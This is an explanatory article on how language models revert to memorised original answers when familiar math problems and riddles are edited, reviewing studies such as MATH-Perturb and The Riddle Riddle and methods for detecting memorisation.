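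A model can also revert to the kind of answer the original question required. The hard version of the rounding problem requires only the smallest solution, but in 5 of 20 runs o1-mini listed both 10 and 13, as if it still had to find every solution. Checking for the original answer, which was 5, does not detect this error.

Huang and colleagues also read 20 error cases to estimate the influence of memorisation. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to it, far more than the 15.0% and 7.6% that matched the original answer. The reading covered only problems where the model had solved the original or the simple version, so the figures are not directly comparable. But even if every match came from those problems, matches would make up only 16% of o1-mini's errors on them and 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The sample is small, and the researchers' definition of memorisation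 includes using an old method without checking that it fits. Still, the results suggest that checking for the original answer detects less than half of the errors in which a model failed to respond properly to an edit.

### A baseline for chance

A model that followed the new rules perfectly would still give the ordinary answer whenever that answer remained correct. O'Brien and colleagues therefore compare how often models give the ordinary answer with the share of questions for which it is still correct. Even large models such as Qwen2.5 32B gave it more often than that. The comparison does not account for mistakes that happen to match the ordinary answer.

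One way to estimate coincidental matches is to compare each wrong answer with the original answers to *other* questions. A model has no reason to give the original answer to question B when it is answering question A, so any match is a coincidence. If 2 is a common answer on the test, a model that often gives 2 will produce many such matches. The following invented table shows six modified questions that a model got wrong.

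| Question | Original answer | Model's answer | Match? | Matches with the other five original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | No | 0 of 5 |
| D | 2 | 5 | No | 1 of 5 |
| E | 1/12 | 2 | No | 2 of 5 |
| F | 40 | 40 | Yes | 0 of 5 |

The model gave the original answer three times, which is half of its errors. The last column adds up to 0 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/5 + 2/5 + 0 = 0.8, the number of matches expected by chance. That leaves about 2.2 matches, or 37% of the errors, that common answers do not explain. The matches on A and F are better evidence than the one on B, because no other question has 12 or 40 as its original answer.

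Six errors are too few for a firm conclusion, because 66 of the 720 ways to reassign the six original answers to the six questions, or 9%, produce three or more matches. With hundreds of errors, a program can shuffle the answers thousands of times and count how often a shuffle produces at least as many matches as the model did. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline for *n*_same, so it is unclear how many of Llama-3.1-8B's 18 matches, for example, occurred by chance.

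Shuffling would not account for the model that left out the last fence post. Its answer matched because of how the two fence questions are related, not because 9 is a common answer. To estimate how often such matches occur, researchers could write new pairs of questions that no model has seen, with the same kinds of edit and similar difficulty. Any matches on the new pairs would come from ordinary mistakes, so a higher match rate on the famous questions would suggest that memorization contributes to the matches.

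The results of Zhao and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison, because some of their problems are newer than others and less likely to be in the training data. The share of answers that matched the original was 2.9% on MATH-500, 1.1% on the 2024 AIME and 0.4% on the 2025 AIME. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but coincidental matches are also less likely on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on easier problems, where small numbers are common. The drop between the two AIME years is better evidence because the format is the same, though each year supplied only 28 problems.

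## Whether the model is reciting: response similarity and recall tests

A model that gives the original answer may have copied a solution from its training text, or it may have written a new argument that reaches the same answer. The final answer is the same in both cases, so researchers use other evidence. *Response similarity* is how closely the full text of a model's response to the modified question matches its response to the original. A *recall test* checks whether the model has memorised the original question, usually by giving it the opening words and asking for the rest.

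### Three measures of similarity

*Edit distance*, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, can compare full responses as well as questions. Turning "mother" into "father" takes two substitutions, so the distance is 2. Dividing by the six letters of "mother" gives a normalised distance of 0.33. A normalised distance of 0 means the texts are identical. It can exceed 1 if the second text is much longer than the first. Turning "No" into "Nobody knows" takes ten insertions, so the normalised distance is 10/2, or 5.

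*ROUGE-L* compares words instead of characters. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The usual score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts, so identical texts score 1. "The surgeon is the boy's mother" and "The surgeon is his mother" share the four-word sequence "the surgeon is mother", so their score is 8/11, or 0.73.

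The table compares three replies with "The surgeon is the boy's mother".

| Reply | Same answer? | Normalised edit distance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon is the boy's father | No | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| The surgeon is his mother | Yes | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| She is his mum | Yes | 0.68 | 0.20 |

By both measures, the reply with a different answer is the closest to the original, because only one word has changed. "She is his mum" is the furthest away, although it gives the original answer.

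Embedding similarity, the cosine measure that Huang and colleagues used to compare questions, is better at matching texts that mean the same thing in different words. But correct solutions to two similar problems also have similar meanings, so a high cosine does not show that either solution came from memory. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an attempt to stop Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, from copying its training text by altering its internal activity. At one setting, exact copies became less common, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of those outputs may have been altered copies and others ordinary text on the same subject, and the cosine measure cannot distinguish them.

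### Why a baseline is needed

Language models usually generate each token partly at random, so two responses to the same question are rarely identical. Researchers need to know how much such responses vary before they can interpret a measurement of similarity.

Suppose that two responses to the original question differ by 0.5 on average, and that responses to unrelated questions differ by 0.75. If the response to a modified question is 0.5 away from the response to the original, the edit has made no visible difference to the text. If it is 0.75 away, they are no more alike than responses to unrelated questions. Both reference points are needed to interpret a distance. Unrelated English texts of equal length usually have a distance well below 1, because many letters line up by chance.

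The baseline also has to come from the same kind of question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, compared the responses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, before and after further training. The ROUGE-L scores were 0.56 to 0.60 on MATH-500 but 0.19 to 0.28 on arithmetic problems newly generated by a program. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the model had memorised MATH-500. That is plausible, and they had other evidence for it, but the gap may also partly reflect the type of question. Solutions to competition problems share many stock phrases, while two long calculations can diverge after a single different number.

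### The matching responses in MATH-Perturb

When a model gave the original answer to a modified question, Huang and colleagues measured the edit distance between its full responses to the modified and original questions, then divided it by the length of the response to the original. On the hard perturbations, the 18 models gave the original answer 215 times in total. Only one of those responses, from Gemma-2-9B, was identical to the model's response to the original question.

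The table gives the distances for eight of the models on the hard perturbations.

| Model | Matching responses | Smallest distance | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7 | 0 | 0.662 | 1.08 |
| Mathstral-7B | 13 | 0.105 | 0.586 | 0.984 |
| Deepseek-math-7B | 11 | 0.121 | 1.5 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 0.257 | 0.866 | 1.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 0.461 | 0.741 | 1.92 |
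| GPT-4o | 14 | 0.489 | 0.777 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10 | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.976 |
| o1-mini | 9 | 0.559 | 14.7 | 126.0 |

The researchers also read the responses and found no other case where the wording had collapsed into the original. They concluded that models gave matching answers more often because they ignored or misunderstood the changed assumptions than because they naively recited training material.

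The distances support this conclusion best for the commercial models. Of the nine, only Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a pair with a distance below 0.46 on the hard perturbations. Some of the small open models came much closer to copying. Mathstral-7B's closest pair differed by about one edit per ten characters. On the simple perturbations, MAmmoTH2-8B produced a pair with a distance of 0.002, or about two edits per thousand characters, which is effectively a copy. Near-copies were rare, but Gemma-2-9B was not the only model to produce one.

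The averages are harder to interpret. One pair, with a distance of 126, accounts for nearly all of o1-mini's average of 14.7, and the other eight average about 0.8. A distance of 126 means that the response to the modified question was at least 126 times as long as the response to the original. Added length can also hide copying. A response that repeats the original solution word for word and then adds a check of the same length has a distance of 1, which makes it look like a completely different text.

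Huang and colleagues give no baseline for these distances, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 0.741 could be typical of two responses to the same question or of two unrelated responses. Reading the responses partly makes up for this, because a person would notice a copied passage in a longer text.

These comparisons are also limited because both texts came from the model. Identical texts may repeat a solution the model devised itself, and different texts may draw on two published solutions to the same problem. Comparing responses with published solutions tests recitation more directly. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) did this for Minerva, an early mathematical model from Google, using 256 generated solutions to each of 5,000 MATH test problems. For 160 of the problems, at least one correct solution closely matched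 the official one, and the matching solutions tended to be short. Discarding them had little effect on Minerva's accuracy.

The team also searched the mathematical web pages Minerva was trained on for 100 problems that the model solved especially consistently. They read the 250 most similar passages and found none of the problems. Minerva is now very old, and these checks concerned correct answers. It would be useful to make the same comparison for responses that revert to the original answer, since it could show whether they follow the original problem's published solution.

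### Training problems and test problems

Comparing a model's results on the training and test portions of MATH is another way to check for memorisation. MetaMath-13B did better on the training problems than on the test problems, but lost that advantage once the problems were edited, as a model that had memorised them would. The table shows the same comparison for six other models.

| Model | Original: training / test | Simple: training / test | Hard: training / test |
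|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2% / 33.0% | 44.5% / 33.9% | 18.9% / 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% / 24.4% | 35.4% / 26.1% | 11.0% / 8.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3% / 27.0% | 42.1% / 27.8% | 16.5% / 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% / 64.4% | 61.0% / 63.5% | 37.8% / 41.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% / 67.0% | 57.3% / 60.0% | 38.4% / 39.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% / 94.8% | 93.3% / 97.4% | 79.3% / 77.4% |

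Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern. Its advantage on the training portion is 21 percentage points for the originals, 9 for the simple perturbations and 2 for the hard ones. Mathstral-7B keeps most of its advantage after a simple edit, so memorised answers cannot explain much of it. Training on these problems may have taught the model methods that still work with new numbers, or the problems may be easier for it for some other reason. The larger commercial models show no consistent advantage on either portion.

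The test portion is an imperfect control because it has been public since 2021 and could have entered the training data by accident. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost 5 to 7 points on the test problems after a simple edit. This could be a sign of contamination, but the drop amounts to only six to eight of the 115 problems, so it could also be chance.

The comparison also uses accuracy, which is only indirectly related to answer collapse. If memorised solutions cause models to revert to the original answers, those answers should appear more often on problems from the training portion. Huang and colleagues did not publish the number of matches with the original answers separately for the two portions.

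### Asking for the rest of the question

A recall test checks whether a model has memorized the original question, without using a modified version. Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of a math problem and let them continue. In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which is too little to work out the rest of the question. Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

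When Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in May 2025, after both models came out, neither model reproduced any of the endings, and they answered only 2% and 1% of the problems correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500, including many of the answers.

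The new problems also provide a baseline for ROUGE-L. Both models reproduced none of the endings exactly but still scored about 0.32, because mathematical problems use predictable language. A model can therefore score near 0.3 without having memorized the problems. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.41 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.78.

The result of a recall test depends on how much of the problem the prompt includes. Given the first 80% of each 2025 AIME problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 16.7% of the endings and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 10%. Given the first 60%, neither reproduced any. A short ending is easier to guess, especially when it is a standard instruction about how to give the answer.

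Recall tests are more informative than searching for a question online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that a question's presence on the web does not prove that a model memorised it. A failed recall test does not rule out memorisation, though, because the model may have memorised the question in different words, or memorised the answer without being able to reproduce the question.

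### The Riddle Riddle

*The Riddle Riddle*, a June 2026 study by Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton, combined a recall test with riddles edited to remove the trick. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the edited version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

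The team put all 60 questions to the nine models ten times each and asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the 5,400 responses. A person independently graded 240 of them, and the two sets of grades agreed closely. Every model did worse on the edited riddles, and on average the models solved only about half of them.

The researchers had planned to use strict scoring, which accepts only one answer to each question. Their main results use permissive scoring, which also accepts other valid answers, such as the horse called Sunday. The overall pattern was the same under both.

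Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited riddles, or about 45% of all their responses to them. These errors include cases where a model invented a new trick, so not all of them were reversions to the original answer. The study did not count how many of the wrong answers matched the original.

Unlike the models, the 100 human participants did better on the edited riddles, solving 77.4% of them and 36.7% of the originals under the strict scoring. Each person answered three riddles of each kind on paper, with no time limit. Their success is weak evidence that people resist a remembered answer, because the researchers excluded responses from participants who already knew the riddle. Most of the others probably had no original answer to remember. A closer comparison with the models would use people who know the riddles well.

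For the recall test, the team showed each model the first 40% of a riddle, a cutoff they chose after a small trial of others. The first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, while at 60% much of the remaining text was a generic question such as "How is that possible?" They counted a completion as near-verbatim if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.8.

| Model | Near-verbatim completions | Originals correct | Edited correct |
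|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The three models with the poorest recall all solved more than half of the edited riddles. Five of the other six solved fewer than half. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looked for a trick in only about 3% of its responses to the edited riddles, compared with more than a third for every other model.

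The researchers also analysed the results riddle by riddle, using the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original riddle were 1.43 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84), and its odds of solving the edited version were 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90). If a model had a 50% chance of solving an edited riddle, recall one standard deviation higher would lower that chance to about 43%. This difference is real but modest, so other causes may also contribute.

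The recall scores probably miss some memorised riddles. Qwen3.5 produced close paraphrases of many riddles but only one near-verbatim copy. Riddles also circulate in several versions. The cowboy in the test riddle arrives on Sunday and stays one night, but in another version, which the researchers also quote, he arrives on Friday and stays three days. A model that recited the Friday version perfectly would get a lower recall score.

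### Changing the meaning or only the wording

Another way to check for memorization is to edit a question twice, once to change its meaning and once to change only its wording. A model that relies on a remembered answer should keep giving it when the meaning changes, while a model that depends on the exact text should start to fail when only the wording changes.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026) reports a test of this kind, which used grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The researchers kept only the problems that a model could already solve without writing out any reasoning, because those were the most likely to be memorised. In the first kind of edit, a program changed one number, usually by 1 or 2. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the problem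 without changing any numbers.

Without written reasoning, the models gave the original answer to between 27% and 32% of the English problems with a changed number, and solved between 70% and 86% of the reworded ones. When they could write out their reasoning, they gave the original answer to 16% to 25% of the changed problems and solved 99% to 100% of the reworded ones. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised some answers but mostly worked out the solutions.

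The models had ten attempts at each question, and a single match with the original answer was enough to count, so the figures for the original answer can look high even if the models rarely gave it. If a model gave the original answer in 3.6% of its attempts at every question, about 31% of the questions would have at least one match. When a number in the question changes by 1 or 2, the new answer is also often close to the original answer, so ten rough guesses may include the original by accident. Some of the edits may also have left the correct answer unchanged.

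The results for reworded problems also need a baseline. The researchers selected problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts, and some of those successes would have been lucky. Given ten more attempts at the original wording, the model would probably not have solved every problem again. Part of the apparent loss from rewording may therefore come from this selection.

A high score on reworded problems rules out memory that depends entirely on exact wording, but the model may still have memorised the answer. Someone who knows the surgeon riddle will recognise it in new words and answer "the mother", and a model might do the same with a mathematics problem.

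### Remembering without copying

Verbatim output is rare in *MATH-Perturb*, but models in *The Riddle Riddle* do worse on edited versions of riddles that they can recite. These findings are compatible because memory of the original can cause answer collapse without leaving any copied text in the response. A model may recognise a riddle, give the answer it learned for the original, and write a new explanation. The instruction in *The Riddle Riddle* to explain the answer in one sentence made a new explanation likely, because few published solutions would have exactly that form.

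This fits broader research on memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes several definitions that depend on exact or approximate matches between texts. Such definitions can miss a good deal of what a model has memorised. The filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) blocked every exact copy of training text, but small changes to the prompt still extracted memorised information. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes memory of exact text from memory of facts and of style, and found that models very often learn facts from documents they cannot reproduce.

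Even exact recall may not depend on a stored string of words. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers transferred internal activity from a model that had memorised a passage to one that had never seen it, and the second model then produced parts of the passage. The researchers concluded that models memorise more abstract states as well as particular words.

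A model can also use a supplied answer without saying so. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the modified Chinese problems of Yan and colleagues with the correct answer in the prompt. Average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.17% to 84.75%, but only about 20% of the responses explicitly cited the supplied answer.

The same team also tested five models with conflicting hints. When the prompt combined the correct answer with the reasoning for the original problem, the models were right 56.58% of the time. When it combined the original answer with the correct reasoning, they were right 41.39% of the time. With both the original answer and the original reasoning, accuracy fell to 8.10%. The answer had more influence than the reasoning, though both mattered. These results show that a model can build a response around an answer it already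 has, as it would need to do with a remembered answer, but they don't show what the models had memorised, because the hints were in the prompt.

The correlation in *The Riddle Riddle* does not prove that having memorised a riddle causes a model to fail on the edited version. Famous riddles may have a more recognisable form, so that even a model that had not memorised the exact riddle would answer as if there were a trick. They may also be harder to edit without leaving ambiguity. The analysis accounted for some riddles being harder than others, but it could not rule out every difference of this kind. The correlation also cannot explain what Gemini 3.1 Pro does differently.

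An experiment could determine whether memory of the original riddles causes answer collapse by controlling the training data. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data into which developers had inserted chosen texts a known number of times. After as few as four copies, the models began to favour an inserted sentence over a paraphrase of it. Researchers could insert newly invented riddles into one model's training data in the same way, train an otherwise identical model without them, and test both on edited versions of the riddles. If only the first model gave the original answers, memory of the riddles would be the cause. If both gave the same wrong answers equally often, the cause would have to be the wording of the edited riddles or a general tendency to look for tricks.

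## How a response loses the changed assumption

A wrong response can arrive at the original answer without copying the original solution. Reading it line by line often shows where the edit stopped having any effect. There are four common ways for this to happen:

- *Omission*: the response never mentions the changed condition.
- *Substitution*: the response restates the changed condition as the original one.
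- *Misapplied method*: the response uses the original method without checking that it still fits.
- *Old request*: the response works on the modified problem but then answers what the original question asked for.

Omission and substitution usually lead to the original answer if the edit didn't change the numbers. A misapplied method or an old request often leads to a different wrong answer.

A puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues modifies a well-known riddle in which a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that have not eaten in three years. In the original, he should choose the lions, because they must be dead. In the modified version, the lions have gone only three days without food, and the first room is "full of fireplace of raging fires". The answer key gives the first room, since a fire in a fireplace is harmless. Models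 from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all chose the lions.

Their responses correctly repeated the new figure of three days but still concluded that the lions would be dead or too weak to attack. This is a misapplied method, because the old argument needs a much longer fast. None of the three responses mentioned the fireplace, which is an omission. The mistake about the lions is better evidence of answer collapse, because even a careful reader could take the clumsy phrase about the fire to mean that the whole room was burning.

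The other puzzle involves three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along an edge. Two of the eight combinations of directions avoid a collision, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the modified version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. The three models again gave the original answer. All three replaced the changed assumption with the original one, but only one response made this clear, by stating that it interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The other two stated that each ant chooses between clockwise and counter-clockwise, as if this were in the question. The phrase is odd enough that treating it as a mistake is defensible, provided the response explains this interpretation.

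### The round-table problem

The answer to the original round-table problem is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three people also give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The answer then becomes 20/720, or 1/36.

The new answer is a third of the original one. Three people in seats 4, 5 and 6 can present in six orders, but the person in seat 5 has to go second, which leaves only 4-5-6 and 6-5-4.

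Huang and colleagues printed a response from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that gave 1/12. It went as follows:

1. Three people have to present in a specific order.
2. The first and second presenters must be sitting next to each other.
3. The second and third presenters must be sitting next to each other.
4. "This means all three people must be sitting consecutively around the table."
5. The probability is 1/12.

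The response loses the change at step 4. The statement there is true, since three people who meet the conditions in steps 2 and 3 do sit in consecutive seats. But three people in consecutive seats do not always meet those conditions. If the people in seats 4, 5 and 6 present in the order 4-6-5, the first and second presenters are not neighbours. The response keeps only the requirement that the three sit together, which turns the hard version back into the original problem. It then counts all six orders for each group instead of two, which makes the probability three times too high.

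This is a substitution, although it looks like an ordinary simplification. People also summarise conditions when they solve problems, and the summary would have been harmless if the response had still accounted for the order. Someone who had never seen the original question could make the same mistake, so the response alone does not prove that memory caused it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the problem in 10 of its 20 runs, and three of its 10 errors followed this path. The model could therefore use the information about order, but did not do so reliably. With only 10 errors, the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

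### The rounding problem

The original rounding problem asks for every solution to its equation, while the hard version asks for the *smallest* whole number *n* that satisfies ⌊*n*²/9⌋ − ⌊*n*/3⌋² = 2.

To solve it, write *n* as 3*k* + *r*, where *r* is the remainder after division by 3. Then ⌊*n*/3⌋ is *k*, and *n*²/9 is *k*² + 2*kr*/3 + *r*²/9. Subtracting *k*² leaves three cases:

- If *r* = 0, the left side is 0, so there is no solution.
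- If *r* = 1, the left side is ⌊2*k*/3 + 1/9⌋. This equals 2 when *k* is 3 or 4, which gives *n* = 10 and *n* = 13.
- If *r* = 2, the left side is ⌊4*k*/3 + 4/9⌋. For this to equal 2, *k* would have to lie between about 1.17 and 1.92, and no whole number does.

The smallest solution is 10. In the response that Huang and colleagues printed, o1-mini divided the problem into cases by remainder, found that *k* could be 3 or 4, and correctly derived 10 and 13. It then gave both numbers as its final answer. The model made this mistake in five of its 20 runs and answered correctly in the other 15.

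Here the response adapted to the new numbers and the extra case, but it listed every solution when the question asked only for the smallest. The researchers describe this as memorising the desired outcome of the original problem, since the prompt never asked for all solutions. That is possible, but textbooks and exams very often ask for all the solutions to an equation, so the habit could come from thousands of similar problems. Asking for the smallest solution to newly written equations that have several would help test this. If o1-mini listed every solution just as often, memory of this particular problem would not be needed to explain the error.

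### How many errors fit these patterns

Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation accounted for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They compared wrong solutions to the hard versions of problems with correct solutions to the easier versions. Each model failed the hard version but solved an easier version of between 20% and 47% of the problems. Some errors were ordinary ones, such as faulty arithmetic, unjustified claims, overlooked cases and gaps in mathematical knowledge, and weaker models made more of these.

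Of the 20 errors examined for each model, eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) were of this kind. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and about 11% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two models had the same true rate, samples of this size would still differ by three or more errors about 40% of the time. Such errors were fairly common in both models, but the samples are too small to establish that o1-mini was more prone to them.

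The estimates also depend on judgement. A reader who knows the original solution may see its influence in an error that has another cause, as the round-table example shows. The researchers did not publish a measure of how often two readers agreed. Their category combines ignored assumptions, misapplied methods and answers to old requests, so 40% is not an estimate of the share of o1-mini's errors that were answer collapse.

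### Old methods in the cognitive reflection problems

Misapplied methods are easiest to recognise when a problem has one obvious method and the edit makes that method wrong. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, a 2024 study, made such edits to three types of problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions that psychologists use because each has a tempting wrong answer.

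In the first family, the original question is about the combined price of two items, and the modified version is about a journey to two places whose routes share a stretch, so adding the two distances counts that stretch twice. In the second, the original is about people working together, who make more products when there are more of them, and the modified version is about people walking together, who cover the same distance however many there are. In the third, the number of infections in a city grows by a fixed number each day instead of doubling. If the whole city is infected after six days, half of it is infected after five days when infections double, but after about three when they grow steadily.

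The table gives the averages for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and GLM-4. All of them were told to think step by step.

| Family | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on modified versions | Errors that used the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices to shared routes | 99.1% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Workers to walkers | 73.3% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Doubling to steady growth | 86.8% | 12.5% | 51.4% |

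The 95.9% figure applies only to the first family, where it is also hardest to interpret. Anyone who overlooks the shared stretch would naturally make the mistake of adding the two distances, whether or not they know the original problem. The modified versions in that family were also harder for people, whose accuracy fell by 14%.

The other two families are better evidence that the old problem was interfering, because people found the modified versions easier than the originals, while the models did much worse on them. The human comparison is limited, though, because it used only five researchers from the same laboratory, who each answered a fifth of the problems.

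In the error analysis of the steady-growth problems, between 71.5% and 85.7% of responses, depending on the model, treated the growth as exponential. The share that followed the old solution through to the original answer ranged from 31.8% for GPT-3.5 to 82.7% for GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 was better at completing the exponential calculation.

The researchers also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024. When they changed only the numbers in the doubling problems, the older models' average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 53.1% in the most heavily altered version, while o1-preview's barely changed. But when they changed the principle, which had also caused older models to fail, o1-preview averaged only 10.0% across the three families. On average, 82.5% of its wrong answers came from treating the modified problem as the original and giving the original answer. Because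 all these models are now old, the results are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

### Grading each step

Larger studies need a consistent way to label errors, since a person can read only a few dozen responses closely. In October 2025, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues published a set of 25 familiar puzzles with 149 modified versions. They changed constraints, numbers or other details to give each puzzle a new answer, which was often trivial to find. They tested 11 models, whose commercial versions dated from October 2024 to May 2025.

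The strongest models solved nearly all the original puzzles. The table gives the results on the 149 modified ones.

| Model | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |
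| InternLM | 40 | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22.1% |

Three people graded the six commercial models' answers, and a language model graded those of the five open models. When the language model also graded the commercial models' answers, it agreed with the people about 96% of the time. The scores reflect all kinds of error, including answers that were wrong in new and over-elaborate ways, so they give an upper limit on how often answer collapse occurred. Some puzzles, including the one about the fireplace, also have questionable answer keys.

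To find out where responses went wrong, the team studied 50 of them, ten from each of the open models. They divided every response into sentences and split each sentence into a premise, which is the information it starts from, and a conclusion. They then assigned the step to one of five categories:

| Category | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right | 46–51% |
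| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong | 25–35% together with compounded failure |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong | See above |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right | Under 6% |
| Declarative statement | Repeats a clue or earlier finding | None | 17–19% |

Wrong premises also received a more specific label. Across the five models, the most common was insufficient evidence (24% to 27%), where a premise is true but does not support the conclusion. The others were unsupported assumptions (21% to 23%), misrepresented evidence (18% to 22%), errors carried over from an earlier step (17% to 20%), and faulty assumptions derived from earlier information (13% to 15%).

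These shares came from an automatic classifier built on GPT-4o. It agreed with human labels 71% of the time, while the three human readers agreed with each other 89% to 93% of the time. With classifier agreement this low, a difference of a few percentage points between models or categories means little. Some agreement would also occur by chance, because about half of all steps belong to a single category.

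The categories help find faulty reasoning, but they only partly capture the loss of an edit. Substitution would usually be classed as misrepresented evidence, along with distortions unrelated to the original puzzle. Omission leaves no sentence to grade. In the round-table response, the sentence that dropped the presenters' order would count as a sound step, because its conclusion follows from its premise. A classifier designed for answer collapse would also need the original question, so it could check at each step whether the response was still solving the modified one.

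### Why a small edit can lose

One explanation is that a small edit is weak evidence against a strongly learned pairing of question and answer. The idea comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which argues that models trained to predict text will lean towards probable answers even when a task has only one right answer.

In one task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is identical. Its errors often resembled ordinary text more than the correct message did. For example, it decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users" and the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". In a separate task, it counted a set of 29 letters as 30, a number that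 appears more often in text. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do much better on these tasks.

McCoy and colleagues expressed the argument with Bayes' rule, which shows how to combine an earlier expectation with new evidence. For a modified question, the rule can be written as odds:

P(original answer | text) / P(new answer | text) = [P(original answer) / P(new answer)] × [P(text | original answer) / P(text | new answer)]

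The first ratio on the right is the *prior odds*, or how much more often the original answer is the intended one for questions of this kind. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the exact wording would be if each answer were the intended one. An edit makes this ratio small but not zero, because people misquote riddles and mistype numbers.

Suppose the original answer to a famous riddle is 10,000 times as common as the new one, and the edited wording is 1,000 times as probable if the writer means it as if they don't. The odds are then 10,000 × 1/1,000, or 10 to 1 in favour of the original answer. If these are the only two possible answers, the original has a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. The table shows the results for other invented numbers.

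| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Resulting odds | Probability of original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous riddle, small edit | 10,000 to 1 | 1/1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Famous riddle, unmistakable edit | 10,000 to 1 | 1/100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Little-known riddle, small edit | 10 to 1 | 1/1,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The same small edit is easily enough to change the answer to the little-known riddle but not to the famous one. This fits Fascendini and colleagues' finding that models did worse on the edited version of a riddle when they could recite more of the original. It also fits the mixed results of repeated runs on the round-table problem, as would happen if both answers had a substantial probability.

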